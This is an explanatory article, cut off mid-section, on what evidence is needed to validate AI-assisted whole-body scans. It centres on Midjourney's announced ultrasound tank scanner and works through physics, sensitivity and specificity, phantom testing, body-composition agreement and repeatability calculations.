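# Whole-body medical scans made with AI: the evidence needed before their claims can be trusted

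## What is claimed, and the steps from an image to better health

A whole-body scan images most of the body in one examination, usually in someone who has no symptoms. Hospitals use such scans for particular patients, such as to see whether a known cancer has spread. A growing number of companies now sell them directly to healthy people, who pay privately in the hope of catching disease early. Most of these services use magnetic resonance imaging (MRI), which makes pictures from the way hydrogen atoms in the body respond to magnetic fields and radio waves. Machine-learning software is now used at several stages between the sensor and the doctor's report, and the term "AI scan" is applied loosely to products that use it in quite different ways.

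On June 17, 2026, Midjourney, a company known for its AI image generator, announced a whole-body ultrasound scanner. A customer stands on a platform that sinks into a tank of warm water at about five centimeters a second, passing through a ring of sensors. According to Midjourney, the scanner has half a million sensor elements, each the size of a grain of sand and able to both send and record sound waves. The waves change shape wherever the density or stiffness of the tissue changes, so a cluster of computers can use the recorded waves to compute a map of the tissue. This computation, from raw sensor signals to a picture, is called reconstruction. The sensors come from Butterfly Network, a maker of handheld ultrasound devices, which says that each current prototype contains 40 of its chip modules and also gives a total of about half a million sensors.

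Midjourney wants a scan to take no more than 60 seconds and produce a three-dimensional map of the body, detailed to a fraction of a millimeter, that "looks a lot like today's MRIs". It plans to open its first spa, which would offer scans alongside hot tubs and saunas, in San Francisco around the end of 2027. By 2031 it wants more than 50,000 scanners worldwide and capacity for a billion scans a month, according to The Next Web's *Midjourney says its new full-body scanner beats an MRI* (2026). At the launch event, Midjourney's founder, David Holz, called the result "in many ways superior to even MRI machines".

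The argument for the project is that if ultrasound scans were quick and cheap, people could have them often, and each person's earlier scans would serve as the baseline for the next. MRI is slow and expensive, and computed tomography (CT) exposes people to X-rays, which makes doctors reluctant to repeat it, whereas ultrasound uses no X-rays. Lawler (2026) reported in *Midjourney goes from generating cat images to full-body ultrasound scans* that Holz would like daily measurements of how the body responds to diet and exercise, and Butterfly's chief executive, Joseph DeVivo, spoke of weekly use. Hart (2026) interviewed independent specialists for *Something's off with Midjourney's pivot to body scanners*. Venkatesh Murthy, a cardiologist and radiology professor at the University of Michigan, welcomed the working prototype. Mark Anastasio, who studies imaging at Washington University in St.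 Louis, thought the idea plausible and said other researchers had recently demonstrated whole-body prototypes built on related methods.

### What the company showed

Midjourney published a handful of images with the announcement, showing slices through abdomens and thighs and animated passes through a torso and a pair of legs. Each slice fades between a gray reconstruction and a version in which AI has colored the organs and tissues. None of the images shows a head. The machine does not fully submerge the head, and the skull would make it hard to image with ultrasound anyway. Holz said at the launch that about a dozen people had been through the scanner.

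The company also released a scan of a phantom, a manufactured test object of known shape and composition. Midjourney's caption describes it as a check on how cleanly structures separate under controlled conditions. This is a sensible check, since the image can be compared with the phantom's known structure. But the caption includes no figure for how far the image departs from the phantom's real dimensions, so readers can judge only how clean it looks.

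The 60-second scan is a goal. According to Tech-ish (2026), the prototype takes about 20 minutes because the machine cannot yet move its data fast enough. Launch notes in the AI newsletter Latent Space allow a rough check on that explanation. They give about 40 gigabytes of data per slice of the body and a capture rate of about 17 gigabytes a second, so each slice takes about 2.4 seconds to record. In 60 seconds the machine could record about 25 slices. Over a meter and a half of body, those would lie 6 centimeters apart, and many tumors would fit between them. In 20 minutes it could record about 500, or one every 3 millimeters. The same notes list 40 units of 8,960 elements each, about 358,000 in total, well short of the announced half a million. Neither Midjourney nor Butterfly has explained the difference.

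Most of the other numbers depend on whether a scan takes 20 minutes or 60 seconds. The Next Web gives 60 to 90 minutes for a whole-body MRI, so a one-minute scan would be 60 to 90 times as fast, which is roughly what Midjourney means by "nearly a hundred times the speed". A 20-minute scan would be only three to four and a half times as fast. A billion scans a month from 50,000 machines is 20,000 per machine, or about one every two minutes, day and night. Machines that need 20 minutes per person could do about a tenth of that, even if they never stopped. Some coverage, including Lawler's, nonetheless reported the target of about 60 seconds as the time a scan takes.

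Specialists who looked at the published images were mostly unimpressed by the comparison with MRI. Murthy told Hart that the images were "decidedly low-res" and that the claims about resolution were theoretical. Anastasio said that no current evidence showed that detailed ultrasound scans of this kind were as good as MRI. William Morrison, a radiologist at Thomas Jefferson University, noticed that the people in the pictures were very thin, which makes ultrasound images look better because fat weakens sound waves. These opinions are based on a few pictures on a website, and the raw data might look better. But when Hart asked about the comparison, the company's head of medical, Tom Calloway, conceded that the first-generation scanner would not replace MRI or CT, though he said it would be good at imaging muscle and fat.

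The specialists who spoke to Hart in the week after the launch all asked where the proof was. In June, Midjourney cited no completed trial or published paper on the machine. The company promised in its roadmap to run research trials over the following twelve months, until mid-2027, but no results seem to have been published so far.

### Three claims folded into one

Much of the confusion about the scanner comes from running together three claims that need different evidence.

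One claim is that the image is faithful, meaning that it shows what is in the body, in the right place and at the right size, without adding or omitting anything. Describing an image as one that "looks a lot like today's MRIs" implies this without quite stating it, since an image can resemble an MRI in style and still be wrong about a particular patient's liver.

Another claim is that the image reveals disease. Even an accurate image may fail to do this. If an early tumor is exactly as stiff as the tissue around it, a perfect map of tissue stiffness will not show it.

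The most ambitious claim is that scans help people live longer or better. Midjourney relies on this claim when it cites an estimate that enough early imaging could avert 30% of all deaths. Supporting the claim requires evidence that finding a disease sooner helps patients, which depends on the treatments available and on how the disease would have progressed if left untreated.

Midjourney plans at first to sell "detailed body composition maps", which measure muscle, fat and other tissue, as a wellness product that makes no claim to diagnose anything. Murthy thought body composition was a plausible use, but objected that much of the messaging is about cancer screening and longer life. A customer could easily believe that the scan had looked for cancer. Scott Reeder, a radiologist at the University of Wisconsin, worried that someone might skip a mammogram or a colonoscopy because a Midjourney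 scan seemed to have covered it.

Midjourney wants to maximize the "megabytes per second per dollar" of information about the body, but this measure does not help to distinguish the claims. Megabytes count how much data a machine records, and a noisy recording takes up as much space as a clean one, often more once both are compressed. They do not show whether the recorded echoes contain anything a doctor could use, which is what matters to the customer.

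### The four jobs AI can do in a scan

AI can enter a scan at four points, and it can do different damage at each.

AI can reconstruct the image. Midjourney's scanner uses a form of ultrasound tomography. Conventionally, a program for this kind of imaging starts with a guess at the map of the tissue, simulates how sound waves would travel through it, compares the simulated waves with the recorded ones, and corrects the guess until the two agree. A neural network can do some or all of this work instead. It learns from many examples which signals usually go with which images, and where the signals don't fully determine the image, it fills in what was typical of its examples.

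AI can enhance an existing image by removing noise, sharpening edges or adding apparent resolution. This also changes the picture itself, so a mistake can add a false structure or remove a real one.

AI can label each point in the image as liver, kidney, muscle or fat, which is called segmentation. The image itself doesn't change, so a radiologist can ignore a wrong label. But any number computed from the labels, such as a muscle's volume, will be off by as much as the labels are.

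AI can also read the image for disease by marking a suspicious spot, estimating how likely it is to be cancer, or drafting the report. In this role, its errors are missed diseases or false alarms, and someone else can still check the image.

Companies that sell whole-body MRI differ in how they make the picture. Prenuvo's clinics sell a whole-body MRI made from an ordinary MRI measurement and read by radiologists. Ezra, which the lab-testing company Function Health bought in 2025, sells a shorter whole-body MRI and has used AI software to clean up the noisier images that a quicker scan produces. The term "AI-generated" fits a product in which a trained network computes the picture, and partly fits one in which a network reworks the picture afterwards. It is a poor description of a conventional MRI with software that outlines organs or helps a radiologist with the report.

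Midjourney certainly uses AI for labeling, since the company describes the colored overlays on its sample slices as AI segmentation. It has not offered to read scans for disease. Its own people have given accounts of reconstruction and enhancement that are hard to reconcile. Holz said, in a remark that The Next Web took from Bloomberg, that the company was "not even using any AI in this yet", and credited its hardware and ordinary software. Calloway told Hart that the scanner uses AI and specialized chips to handle the volume of data, and that AI helps "to enable lossless compression and dramatically speed up processing". Outside accounts also conflict. *Preliminary Thoughts On The Midjourney Scanner*, a blog post by Scott Alexander on Astral Codex Ten, describes AI turning the echoes into a 3D picture, whereas The Next Web describes the imaging as ultrasound and signal processing, with AI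 only for the labels.

The two statements from inside the company may be compatible. Lossless compression gives back exactly the data that went in, so a network used for it cannot alter the image, and Holz may have meant only that no AI forms the picture. "Speed up processing" is ambiguous. It could refer to the scheduling of computation, which is harmless, or to a network that replaces the slow part of the reconstruction. If it means the second, AI does help to make the picture, and somebody should test the network for invented structures. Midjourney could settle the matter by publishing its reconstruction method. Until it does, the most likely reading is that the pictures shown in June were not AI-generated. But Holz did say "yet", and a company that needs to cut 20 minutes to one has an obvious reason to try learned shortcuts.

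None of this has much to do with the generative AI Midjourney is known for. Buntz (2026), in *AI image firm Midjourney spins up health division, unveils ‘Ultrasonic CT’*, examined the licensing deal with Butterfly and found no generative AI in it.

### Scoring a test on 1,000 people

Whether a scan reveals disease is a question with a standard method of scoring, and the terms recur wherever anyone argues about screening. Suppose that 1,000 people without symptoms have a scan, that 20 of them have a particular cancer, and that the results come out like this:

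| | Has the cancer | Does not have it | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Scan flags the person | 18 | 98 | 116 |
| Scan clears the person | 2 | 882 | 884 |
| Total | 20 | 980 | 1,000 |

Prevalence is the share of the people tested who have the disease, here 20 in 1,000, or 2%. Sensitivity is the share of people with the disease that the scan flags, here 18 of 20, or 90%. Specificity is the share of people without the disease that the scan clears, here 882 of 980, also 90%. Sensitivity is calculated only from the left-hand column of the table and specificity only from the middle one, so a scanner can do well on one and badly on the other. For example, a machine that flagged everybody would have a sensitivity of 100% and a specificity of zero.

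To fill in the table, researchers need to find out who really has the cancer without relying on the scan being tested. The best available method for doing this is called the reference standard. For a suspicious lump, it is usually a biopsy, in which a pathologist examines a piece of the tissue. Nobody would biopsy 884 people with clear scans, so for them researchers typically wait a year or more and count the cancers that turn up. This makes reliable accuracy studies slow, and it is one reason a company can have striking pictures long before it has measured its scan's sensitivity.

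About a dozen people had been through Midjourney's scanner by June, which is too few to estimate its sensitivity. Sensitivity is the share of people with a cancer whom the scan detects, so it can't be calculated if nobody scanned has the cancer. At a prevalence of 2%, the chance that a random dozen includes no cases is about 78%.

Body composition needs a different kind of score because the output is a quantity, not a yes or no. A study would compare, for example, the scanner's measurement of muscle volume with that of an established method in the same people, and report how much they differ. This study would be much easier to run because it needs neither cases of rare disease nor years of waiting, so it is a fair first test of whether Midjourney's machine does what the company proposes to sell.

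### From a good picture to a longer life

Dennis Fryback, a decision scientist, and John Thornbury, a radiologist, described all the steps from an image to better health in *The Efficacy of Diagnostic Imaging* (1991). They sorted the evidence for an imaging test into six levels, and researchers who assess medical tests still use their scheme or a similar one.

| Level | What a study has to show | Example for a whole-body scan |
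|---|---|---|
| 1. Technical quality | The images are sharp, faithful and repeatable | A phantom's known dimensions come out right, twice running |
| 2. Diagnostic accuracy | Readers can tell people with a disease from people without it | Sensitivity and specificity for kidney cancer |
| 3. Diagnostic thinking | The result changes what the doctor believes is wrong | A mass that the doctor had no reason to suspect |
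| 4. Treatment decisions | The result changes what the doctor does | The patient has surgery that would not otherwise have happened |
| 5. Patient outcome | Patients live longer or better because of it | Fewer deaths among people offered the scan than among similar people who were not |
| 6. Value to society | The benefit justifies the cost to everyone | More health gained than the same money would buy elsewhere |

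Fryback and Thornbury argued that a test must succeed at the lower levels to succeed at the higher ones, but that success at the lower levels does not guarantee success higher up. This is because each level adds something the machine does not control. Success at level 2 depends on biology, as with the tumor that is exactly as stiff as its surroundings, and success at level 3 depends on what the doctor already knows. Murthy remarked that some bathroom scales measure body composition almost as accurately as the scanner, so a tank of water and half a million sensors could measure somebody's body fat very well and give the doctor almost no new information.

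The later steps can fail in other ways. A scan may make a doctor surer of a diagnosis without changing the treatment, because the treatment is the same either way or none exists. A scan may also change the treatment but not help the patient, for example when a surgeon removes a growth that would never have caused trouble and the operation leads to an infection. And a scan that does help the people who have it may take up so many follow-up appointments that other patients lose more than the scanned patients gain.

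Midjourney's three claims fall on levels 1, 2 and 5, skipping levels 3 and 4, which concern doctors' decisions. The evidence published in June covers only the beginning of level 1. The planned trials, which Midjourney described as a way to "show off the raw capabilities" of the system, seem to be level 1 work too, which is the right place to start. Murthy put the remaining work in much the same order as Fryback and Thornbury: high-quality images, then an understanding of their clinical value, then proof of a net benefit to patients.

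If a new scanner produces the same images as an old one, or at least leads doctors to the same diagnoses, researchers don't need to repeat every trial that established the old one's value. Hospitals routinely replace MRI machines on this principle. Midjourney could rely on decades of MRI evidence if its scanner were comparable to MRI in this way, but the company has not yet shown that it is. Even then, the strongest evidence for MRI comes from patients whom a doctor had some reason to scan. Radiologists still dispute whether whole-body MRI benefits healthy people, so the same question would remain open for a scanner that matched MRI in every respect.

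## Testing the scanner itself: physics, test objects and repeat scans

Whether ultrasound can match MRI is first a question of physics, and engineers can test most of it in a water tank without patients.

### From sound waves to a map

An ordinary ultrasound probe sends a pulse of sound into the body and times the echoes. Sound crosses soft tissue at about 1,540 meters a second, so an echo that returns after 65 microseconds (millionths of a second) came from about 5 centimeters down. The probe covers only the wedge of tissue in front of it and records only the sound that bounces back. Ultrasound tomography puts sensors all the way around the body, with water between them and the skin, and also records the sound that passes through.

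Garrett, Xu and colleagues built a machine of this kind at Caltech and described it in *Whole cross-sectional human ultrasound tomography* (2026). The volunteer sits in a tank while a transmitter circles the body in 10 seconds, sending 1,800 pulses. A ring of 512 receivers, 60 centimeters across, records each pulse, and a computer uses the recordings to make three maps of a slice of the body.

The computer builds the map of reflectivity from the echoes. For every point in the slice, it works out how long a pulse would take to reach that point and travel on to each receiver, then adds up what the receivers recorded at those moments. If the point reflects sound, the recordings reinforce one another, and if it doesn't, they mostly cancel. The map shows boundaries, such as the edge of the liver.

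The map of sound speed comes from the sound that passes through the body. The team scans the tank with and without a person in it and compares the arrival times. Sound takes about 2 microseconds less to cross 10 centimeters of liver, at 1,550 meters a second, than 10 centimeters of water, at 1,500. One path gives only the total difference in arrival time along a line, but with hundreds of thousands of crossing paths the computer can solve for the speed at each point, much as a CT scanner turns X-ray shadows into a slice. The map of attenuation uses the same paths but is calculated from how much the sound weakened along each one.

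This method assumes that sound travels in straight lines, although sound bends as it passes between tissues, and it reduces each recorded wave to an arrival time and a strength. Full-waveform inversion avoids both simplifications. Like conventional tomography programs, it repeatedly guesses, simulates and corrects, but it uses the whole shape of the recorded waves. Geophysicists developed it, according to Physics World's *Ultrasonic CT delivers detailed images of bone microstructure*. *BrainPuzzle* (2025), a paper on ultrasound imaging through the skull, says it produces sharper images than conventional ultrasound but requires heavy computing. Garrett and colleagues plan to adopt it. Even without it, their graphics card needed about 12 minutes to compute each slice of reflectivity.

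The loop can also settle on a wrong answer. It lines up the crests of the simulated wave with those of the recorded one, and if the two are more than half a cycle apart, it lines up the wrong crests. Suppose the first guess is that the tank contains only water. Sound crosses 5 centimeters of liver about 1.1 microseconds sooner than that guess predicts. At a frequency of 2 megahertz (MHz, millions of cycles a second), the error is about two cycles, and the program fails. At 0.3 MHz it is a third of a cycle, which the program can correct. Programs therefore start with low frequencies and work upward. *The First In Vitro and In Vivo Validation of the Hessian-Free Ray-Born* (2025) started from water alone and raised the frequency from 0.3 to 1.25 MHz, using a ring 22 centimeters across. A torso is harder because 10 centimeters of liver puts the guess off by almost two-thirds of a cycle even at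 0.3 MHz, so the program needs a better first guess, such as the map made from arrival times.

### Sharper images, shorter reach

The wavelength of sound is its speed divided by its frequency. Sound travels through tissue at 1,540 meters per second, so at 2 MHz its wavelength is 0.77 millimeters. Higher frequencies have shorter wavelengths and give sharper images, but tissue absorbs them faster. Textbooks put the loss in soft tissue at roughly 0.5 decibels per centimeter for each megahertz, while Garrett and colleagues allow for about 1. Every 10 decibels lost cuts the power tenfold, so a loss of 30 decibels leaves a thousandth of it and a loss of 60 leaves a millionth.

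| Frequency | Wavelength in tissue | Loss over 30 cm, at 0.5 dB per cm per MHz | Loss over 30 cm, at 1 dB per cm per MHz |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 MHz | 1.54 mm | 15 dB | 30 dB |
| 2 MHz | 0.77 mm | 30 dB | 60 dB |
| 5 MHz | 0.31 mm | 75 dB | 150 dB |

Thirty centimeters is about the width of an adult abdomen. It is also the round trip for an echo from the middle of one.

Latent Space's *Midjourney Medical* reports Midjourney's claim that its scanner shows detail of about 0.5 millimeters. Results from two laboratory machines can be used to check this. On the Caltech machine, which works around 1 MHz, a thin wire appears 0.9 millimeters wide within the slice. Zhang, Na and colleagues (2025), in *Rotational ultrasound and photoacoustic tomography of the human body*, measured about 0.4 millimeters at 2.25 MHz. Both figures are a little under 0.6 of a wavelength. By that ratio, showing detail of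 0.5 millimeters requires about 1.8 MHz. At that frequency, 30 centimeters of tissue weakens the sound by 27 to 54 decibels. The claim is therefore physically reasonable for a slim person, but the sound that gets through is 16 to 250 times weaker than it would be at 1 MHz.

Engineers can recover some of this. Garrett and colleagues replaced the short pulse with a 400-microsecond sweep from 0.3 to 2 MHz, which the computer then compresses back into a pulse. By their formula, this raises the signal-to-noise ratio about 26-fold, or 28 decibels. They could also send more power. Of the three safety measures they report, the closest to its limit is an index of heating, at 0.65 against a limit of 6.0. Raising the power ninefold would gain just under 10 decibels, enough at 1.8 MHz to offset the loss through another 5 to 10 centimeters of tissue.

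Larger customers would quickly use up that margin. At 1.8 MHz, a body 40 centimeters wide instead of 30 weakens the sound by a further factor of 8 to 60. This calculation supports the radiologist William Morrison's complaint to Hart that fat both absorbs ultrasound and gives it farther to travel. Calloway replied for Midjourney that CT and MRI also struggle with larger patients and that the company was working on the problem with its partners. The reply is partly fair, but CT has an established remedy, a higher X-ray dose, and Midjourney has not yet shown an image of a larger person.

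### Air, bone and bathwater

Sound reflects wherever two materials differ in acoustic impedance, which is density times sound speed. About 1% of the power reflects where fat meets muscle, which makes a useful echo. Roughly 40% reflects where soft tissue meets bone, and more than 99.9% where tissue meets air. A pocket of gas in the bowel therefore reflects almost all the sound that reaches it, and the lungs are almost opaque to ultrasound.

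Reeder, another radiologist, told Hart that the gut and the organs inside the pelvis would be hard to image without a technician to reposition the probe. A full ring partly solves this problem, since sound that cannot reach an organ from the front may reach it from the side. The Caltech images show the kidneys and the aorta, deep in the abdomen, despite nearby gas and bone. But extra angles do not help when an organ has gas or bone on most sides.

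Bone also makes the computation harder. According to *DA-UCT* (2026), sound travels at about 2,900 meters a second in bone. It therefore crosses 3 centimeters of bone about 9 microseconds sooner than it would cross the same thickness of soft tissue. That difference is nearly three whole cycles even at 0.3 MHz, so full-waveform inversion can easily match the wrong wave crests. In *Hybrid Full Waveform Inversion Assisted by Rytov Approximation* (2026), researchers scanned one woman's thigh in a water tank and recovered the soft tissue, but the femur region remained hard to resolve.

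Wiskin, Malik and colleagues were more optimistic in *Full wave 3D inverse scattering transmission ultrasound tomography* (2020). They imaged the inside of the knee and reported the correct thickness and sound speed for its cartilage. Because a knee is much narrower than an abdomen, ultrasound can take low-loss paths through it that a pelvis does not allow, so this success is weak evidence about the organs Reeder had in mind. As of August 2026, *Simulation-to-Real First-Break Segmentation for Efficient Inversion in Musculoskeletal Ultrasound Tomography* (2026) still described a robust method for measuring muscle and bone as under development.

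Morrison also objected that the water would have to be completely pure, without bubbles or dirt, and that customers might need scrubbing and shaving because hair traps air. Calloway answered that a large degasser under the tank removes the bubbles. At Caltech, Garrett and colleagues got usable images with warm tap water, so purity seems to matter less than Morrison feared. But they also asked volunteers to wipe the bubbles off their abdomens by hand. A degasser removes air from the water, but the air that people carry in on their skin and hair dissolves only slowly.

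Temperature may be as troublesome as bubbles. The launch notes in Latent Space give the speed of sound in the water as 1,481 meters a second, which is the value at about 20 °C. In a warm bath at 35 °C it is about 1,520. The lower number is probably a textbook figure, and a water-only scan of the kind Caltech uses would correct it. The correction has to be accurate, because near 30 °C each degree changes the speed by about 2 meters a second. Over 35 centimeters of water, the distance from Midjourney's ring to its center, a one-degree error shifts an echo by half a millimeter, the size of the finest detail the company claims.

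### Why fine detail does not mean finding tumors

Spatial resolution is the smallest separation at which two objects still appear separate. Engineers usually measure it by imaging a thin wire, which reflects sound strongly. Contrast is how much an object differs from its surroundings in the quantity the machine measures. Detectability is whether a reader can find the object, and it depends on contrast, size and noise.

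A rule of thumb from the physicist Albert Rose predicts whether readers can find an object in an image. The calculation divides the object's contrast by the noise in one cell of the image, then multiplies by the square root of the number of cells the object covers. Readers can find the object reliably if the result is about 5 or more.

Suppose that sound travels 10 meters a second faster in a tumor than in the tissue around it, and that the noise in each 1-millimeter cell is also 10 meters a second. A tumor 5 millimeters across covers about 20 cells, so its score is 1 × √20, or about 4.4, which is just too low. If the cells are half as wide, the tumor covers about 79 of them, but each gathers a quarter of the signal, so the noise doubles and the score is 0.5 × √79, still about 4.4. The image is twice as sharp, but the tumor is just as hard to find. In practice it would be harder, because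 the sharper image needs higher-frequency sound, and less of that gets through. A tumor 10 millimeters across would score 8.9 with either cell size.

Midjourney's phrase "down to a fraction of a millimeter" doesn't specify a direction, so the resolution figure may also describe only one. The Caltech machine resolves 0.9 millimeters within a slice, but each slice is effectively 15 millimeters thick at the center of the ring and 25 at the edge of the usual field of view. A nodule 5 millimeters tall fills a third of the slice's thickness at the center, so it loses roughly two-thirds of its contrast through averaging with the tissue above and below. Midjourney's chips are grids of elements, which should focus better vertically than Caltech's single row.

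Low-contrast features are hard to reconstruct even in small, well-controlled tests. In *Towards 3D fully randomized frequency-domain reconstruction of the speed of sound* (2026), researchers placed four inserts in a breast test case and then reconstructed it. Working one slice at a time produced features that were not in the object. Solving for the whole volume at once gave a cleaner result, but the low-contrast inserts barely appeared.

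The Caltech team tested its sound-speed maps on five tubes of ethanol and water, each about 3 centimeters across, and reported errors under 3%. *Whole Cross-Sectional Human Ultrasound Tomography* (Garrett, Xu and colleagues, 2023), an earlier version of the same paper, lists the individual errors. The largest was 46 meters a second, slightly more than the full range of the color scale on the team's published map of a woman's abdomen, which runs from 1,505 to 1,550 meters a second. Most errors were under 1%, or about 15 meters a second, which is good enough to distinguish the liver from its neighbors. Small objects are harder to measure because they change the sound's arrival time so little. A tumor 1 centimeter wide that differed from its surroundings by 50 meters a second would shift it by 0.2 microseconds. The team suggested that this is why its figures for smaller organs, such as the spleen,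 agreed less well with published values.

### What university prototypes have shown in people

Garrett and colleagues scanned five healthy volunteers, three women and two men. They showed slices of the abdomen and thighs, taken 1 centimeter apart, and compared one woman's abdomen with an MRI scan from a strong (3-tesla) hospital machine. The liver, stomach, kidneys, aorta and spine appear in the right places in both images. This is the best public evidence that whole-body ultrasound can produce a recognizable picture of an adult's insides.

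The comparison is weak evidence of accuracy because it was made by eye, with no score. The team matched the slices using the woman's navel and labeled the organs with an anatomical atlas and advice from a clinician, so nobody had to find an organ without knowing where it should be. She also had a body mass index (BMI) of 18.8, near the bottom of the healthy range. The team acknowledged that a male volunteer's internal organs were harder to see because they were deeper and possibly because he had more gas. His BMI was 25.1, just above the threshold for overweight, and about two in five American adults have a BMI of 30 or more. The team also stated that the scanner's resolution does not match that of clinical CT or MRI.

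None of the five was a patient, so the study could not show whether the machine detects disease. Caltech's *Scanning the Body with Sound* describes the next step as tests at City of Hope, a cancer hospital near Los Angeles, on people with liposarcoma, a rare cancer of fat cells. This is a sensible place to start, but the size of these tumors makes the test easier. They are typically 20 to 25 centimeters at diagnosis, according to the preprint. A scanner could track a tumor of that size well and still miss one of 1 centimeter.

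Zhang and colleagues imaged more of the body, one part at a time. Their machine combines ultrasound with photoacoustic imaging, in which a laser pulse warms the blood slightly, making it give off sound. Each method takes 10 seconds to image a region about 10 centimeters across, and the team used the machine on a head, breasts, a hand and a foot. The head scan was of a patient missing half of the skull after surgery. The team imaged that side, which avoids the main obstacle to ultrasound in the brain. In a news release, the Keck School of Medicine of USC described the result as imaging the body "from head to foot", though it also called the work a proof of concept.

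Garrett and colleagues report that another group had scanned whole piglets. Each scan took 15 to 25 minutes. The animals were dead and about 12 centimeters across, so neither breathing nor body size interfered.

Midjourney's ring has hundreds of thousands of elements, while Caltech's has 512, and it may well make better pictures. At its launch, the scanner was compared with MRI mainly on a thigh, which contains one bone and no gas. A convincing comparison would use the abdomen of a heavier person.

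### A bench program

A company can answer most of the objections above without patients by scanning phantoms, because their contents are known with certainty. Comparing a new reconstruction with an older one shows only how closely the two agree. *The First In Vitro and In Vivo Validation of the Hessian-Free Ray-Born* makes this point about its own benchmark, a full-waveform image, which it notes is not the ground truth.

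The first phantom should test detection. It would contain inserts of perhaps 3, 5, 10 and 20 millimeters, each at several contrasts from 5 to 40 meters a second. Readers who do not know the layout would mark what they see. Some phantoms should contain no inserts, because a blank phantom is the simplest way to detect false structures that the software adds. The result would be a chart of the smallest insert that readers find at each contrast, which is more informative than a single size in millimeters.

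The same inserts should then go into phantoms of different widths, from about 25 to 45 centimeters, with layers of fat-like material up to 6 centimeters thick. The Caltech team tested layers of lard 1 and 2 centimeters thick and measured them as 1.04 and 2.02 centimeters. But the fat on its male volunteer's abdomen was 3.4 centimeters thick, much thicker than either layer of lard. Adding sealed pockets of air and rods that imitate bone would show how much the image degrades behind each.

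The scanner also needs to be tested on moving objects, because the liver moves by a centimeter or more in quiet breathing, about 20 times the size of the detail that Midjourney claims to show. Caltech's volunteers held their breath for each 10-second slice. A 20-minute scan spans some 300 breaths, and even 60 seconds is longer than many people can comfortably hold their breath. Engineers could mount a phantom on a motor that moves it 1 centimeter every few seconds, and compare the images with images of the same phantom at rest.

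Haverin, in the skeptical commentary *Midjourney’s Most Ambitious Image ‘Generation’ Yet*, asked whether the spas would change the water between customers and who would keep 50,000 machines calibrated. The company could respond with data by scanning the same phantom in fresh water, at the end of a busy day and at several temperatures, then repeating the series on at least three machines over several months. Tests on a single prototype, tuned every day by the people who built it, provide very little evidence of how well the machines in a chain of spas will agree.

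### Measuring fat and muscle

The body-composition maps that Midjourney plans to sell first can be checked against two natural references, dual-energy X-ray absorptiometry (DXA or DEXA) and MRI. DXA sends X-rays of two energies through the body and estimates fat, lean tissue and bone from how much of each energy gets through. A scan costs about $50, according to Astral Codex Ten. Garrett and colleagues put the radiation dose at 1 to 10 microsieverts, against a recommended annual limit of 1,000. DXA is a good check on totals, but it flattens the body into two dimensions, so MRI is the better check on the volume of a particular muscle or layer of fat.

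A comparison should report the average error, which shows whether the new machine reads high or low overall, and the limits of agreement, which show how far off it may be for one person. The limits are the average error plus and minus 1.96 times the standard deviation of the individual errors, and about 95% of people's errors should fall between them. Suppose a scanner reads 0.3 kilograms of fat too high on average, with a standard deviation of 1 kilogram. The limits run from about 1.7 kilograms too low to 2.3 too high, so one customer's reading could be off by 2 kilograms even though the average error is small. A study of 100 people would estimate each limit to within about a third of a standard deviation, provided that it included heavier people.

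The Caltech data fall far short of this. The team measured how thick the fat under the skin was along three lines in its slim volunteer. Ultrasound gave 2.0, 1.7 and 1.2 centimeters, and MRI gave 1.9, 1.8 and 1.2. The average error is zero and the standard deviation is 1 millimeter, so the limits of agreement would be about 2 millimeters either way. But with only three values, the true standard deviation could be as much as six times larger. The team also chose places where lying down for the MRI would not deform the fat much.

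An adult has about 1.8 square meters of skin, so a scanner that overstated the thickness of fat by 1 millimeter everywhere would add 1.8 liters, or about 1.6 kilograms, to its estimate of total fat. Random errors in different places would largely cancel, but a consistent error would not, and consistent errors are easy to make. For example, sound travels about 4% more slowly through fat than through water, so software that uses the speed of sound in water overstates the thickness of fat by about 4%.

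Ultrasound seems to be better than the cheapest alternative, skinfold calipers. In the preprint's test on the male volunteer, calipers gave 1.9 centimeters and ultrasound about 3.2, probably because calipers squeeze the fat. A better measurement would be most valuable for visceral fat, which surrounds the internal organs and which doctors link most closely to diabetes and heart disease. But Garrett and colleagues wrote that measuring it may need better images than theirs.

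### Telling a change from noise

According to Latent Space, Holz is especially keen on tracking changes over time, down to less than a millimeter. A constant error doesn't affect measurements of change. A bathroom scale that always reads 2 kilograms too high still shows a loss of 3 kilograms correctly. Tracking change does require repeatability, which is measured by scanning the same people twice. They should leave the tank and get back in between scans, so that the result includes differences in posture and breathing.

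Suppose that five people do this within an hour, and the scanner gives these readings of their total fat:

| Person | First scan (kg) | Second scan (kg) | Difference (kg) | Difference squared |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 20.1 | 20.7 | 0.6 | 0.36 |
| B | 15.3 | 14.5 | −0.8 | 0.64 |
| C | 31.0 | 30.2 | −0.8 | 0.64 |
| D | 24.4 | 25.3 | 0.9 | 0.81 |
| E | 18.2 | 17.9 | −0.3 | 0.09 |

The squared differences add up to 2.54. Dividing by twice the number of people gives 0.254, and the square root of that is about 0.5 kilograms. This is the within-person standard deviation, the typical scatter of readings around one person's true value.

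A change is the difference between two readings that both vary, so its standard deviation is √2 times that of a single reading. The repeatability coefficient, which covers 95% of cases, is therefore 1.96 × √2 = 2.77 times the within-person standard deviation. Here it is about 1.4 kilograms. If a customer's second reading differs from the first by less than that, the scan cannot distinguish a real change from noise. Somebody who loses half a kilogram of fat a week would need almost three weeks to lose that much, so the daily or weekly readings that Holz and Butterfly's chief executive have in mind would mostly show noise.

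Frequent scanning can reduce random measurement error, which is the best argument for a cheap machine. Lihong Wang, who leads the Caltech laboratory, argues that frequent imaging can reveal subtle changes that a single scan cannot. If the errors are random, averaging seven daily scans cuts the standard deviation from 0.5 kilograms to about 0.19, so comparing one week's average with another's could detect a change of about half a kilogram.

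Averaging repeat scans does not remove errors that persist from one scan to the next, such as those caused by a miscalibrated ring or a new version of the labeling software. Averaging scans from one machine also does not remove its differences from other machines. If the machines in a chain of spas differed from one another with a standard deviation of 0.6 kilograms, a customer scanned at two branches would need a change of almost 2.2 kilograms, instead of 1.4 on a single machine, before it could be distinguished from measurement error.

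Measuring more parts of the body also produces more false changes. The coefficient allows 5% of unchanged measurements to look like changes. If the scanner measured 100 muscles, organs and layers of fat, a person whose body had not changed would get about five false changes per visit.

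## When software shapes the image: invented and erased structures

When a fixed formula turns a scanner's signals into an image, engineers can test it on a phantom, such as a plastic cylinder, and expect it to work in much the same way on a person, apart from the effects of movement, gas and body size. They can't expect this of a neural network trained on human anatomy, because part of every image it produces comes from its training examples, and a plastic cylinder resembles none of them. Hallucination is an error specific to this kind of software, in which the image shows a structure that isn't in the body or lacks one that is.

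### What the signals leave open

Most scanners roughly obey one equation:

y = Ax + n

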